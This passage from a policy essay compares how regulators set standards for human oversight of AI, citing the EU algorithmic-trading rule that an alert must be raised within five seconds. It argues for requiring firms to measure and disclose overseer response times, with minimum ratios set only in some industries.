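The EU's lawmakers, the US Defense Department and the UN expert group have all chosen general standards for oversight. The ICRC and Human Rights Watch want stricter and binding rules on weapons, but they have asked for limits on targets and use rather than a minimum number of seconds. Numbers come mostly from regulators that each cover a single industry. Besides the UN rules for cars, the EU's 2017 rules for algorithmic trading require a firm's monitoring system to raise an alert within five seconds of the relevant event. This limit applies only to noticing a fault, and staff must then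 respond "in a timely manner". *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* proposes recording handover times, which would supply part of the ratio's denominator, but none of these bodies or works proposes the ratio itself.

A single value of *k* for all AI systems would be arbitrary, since a needless stop does little harm in a research laboratory and a great deal in an aircraft. There is a better case for a general duty to measure and disclose both times, with minimum ratios only in industries where people know how harms develop. The EU could do this without amending the AI Act again. The July amendment requires the Commission to request technical standards that help companies meet the requirements for high-risk systems, and those standards could specify how to test how much time an overseer needs.
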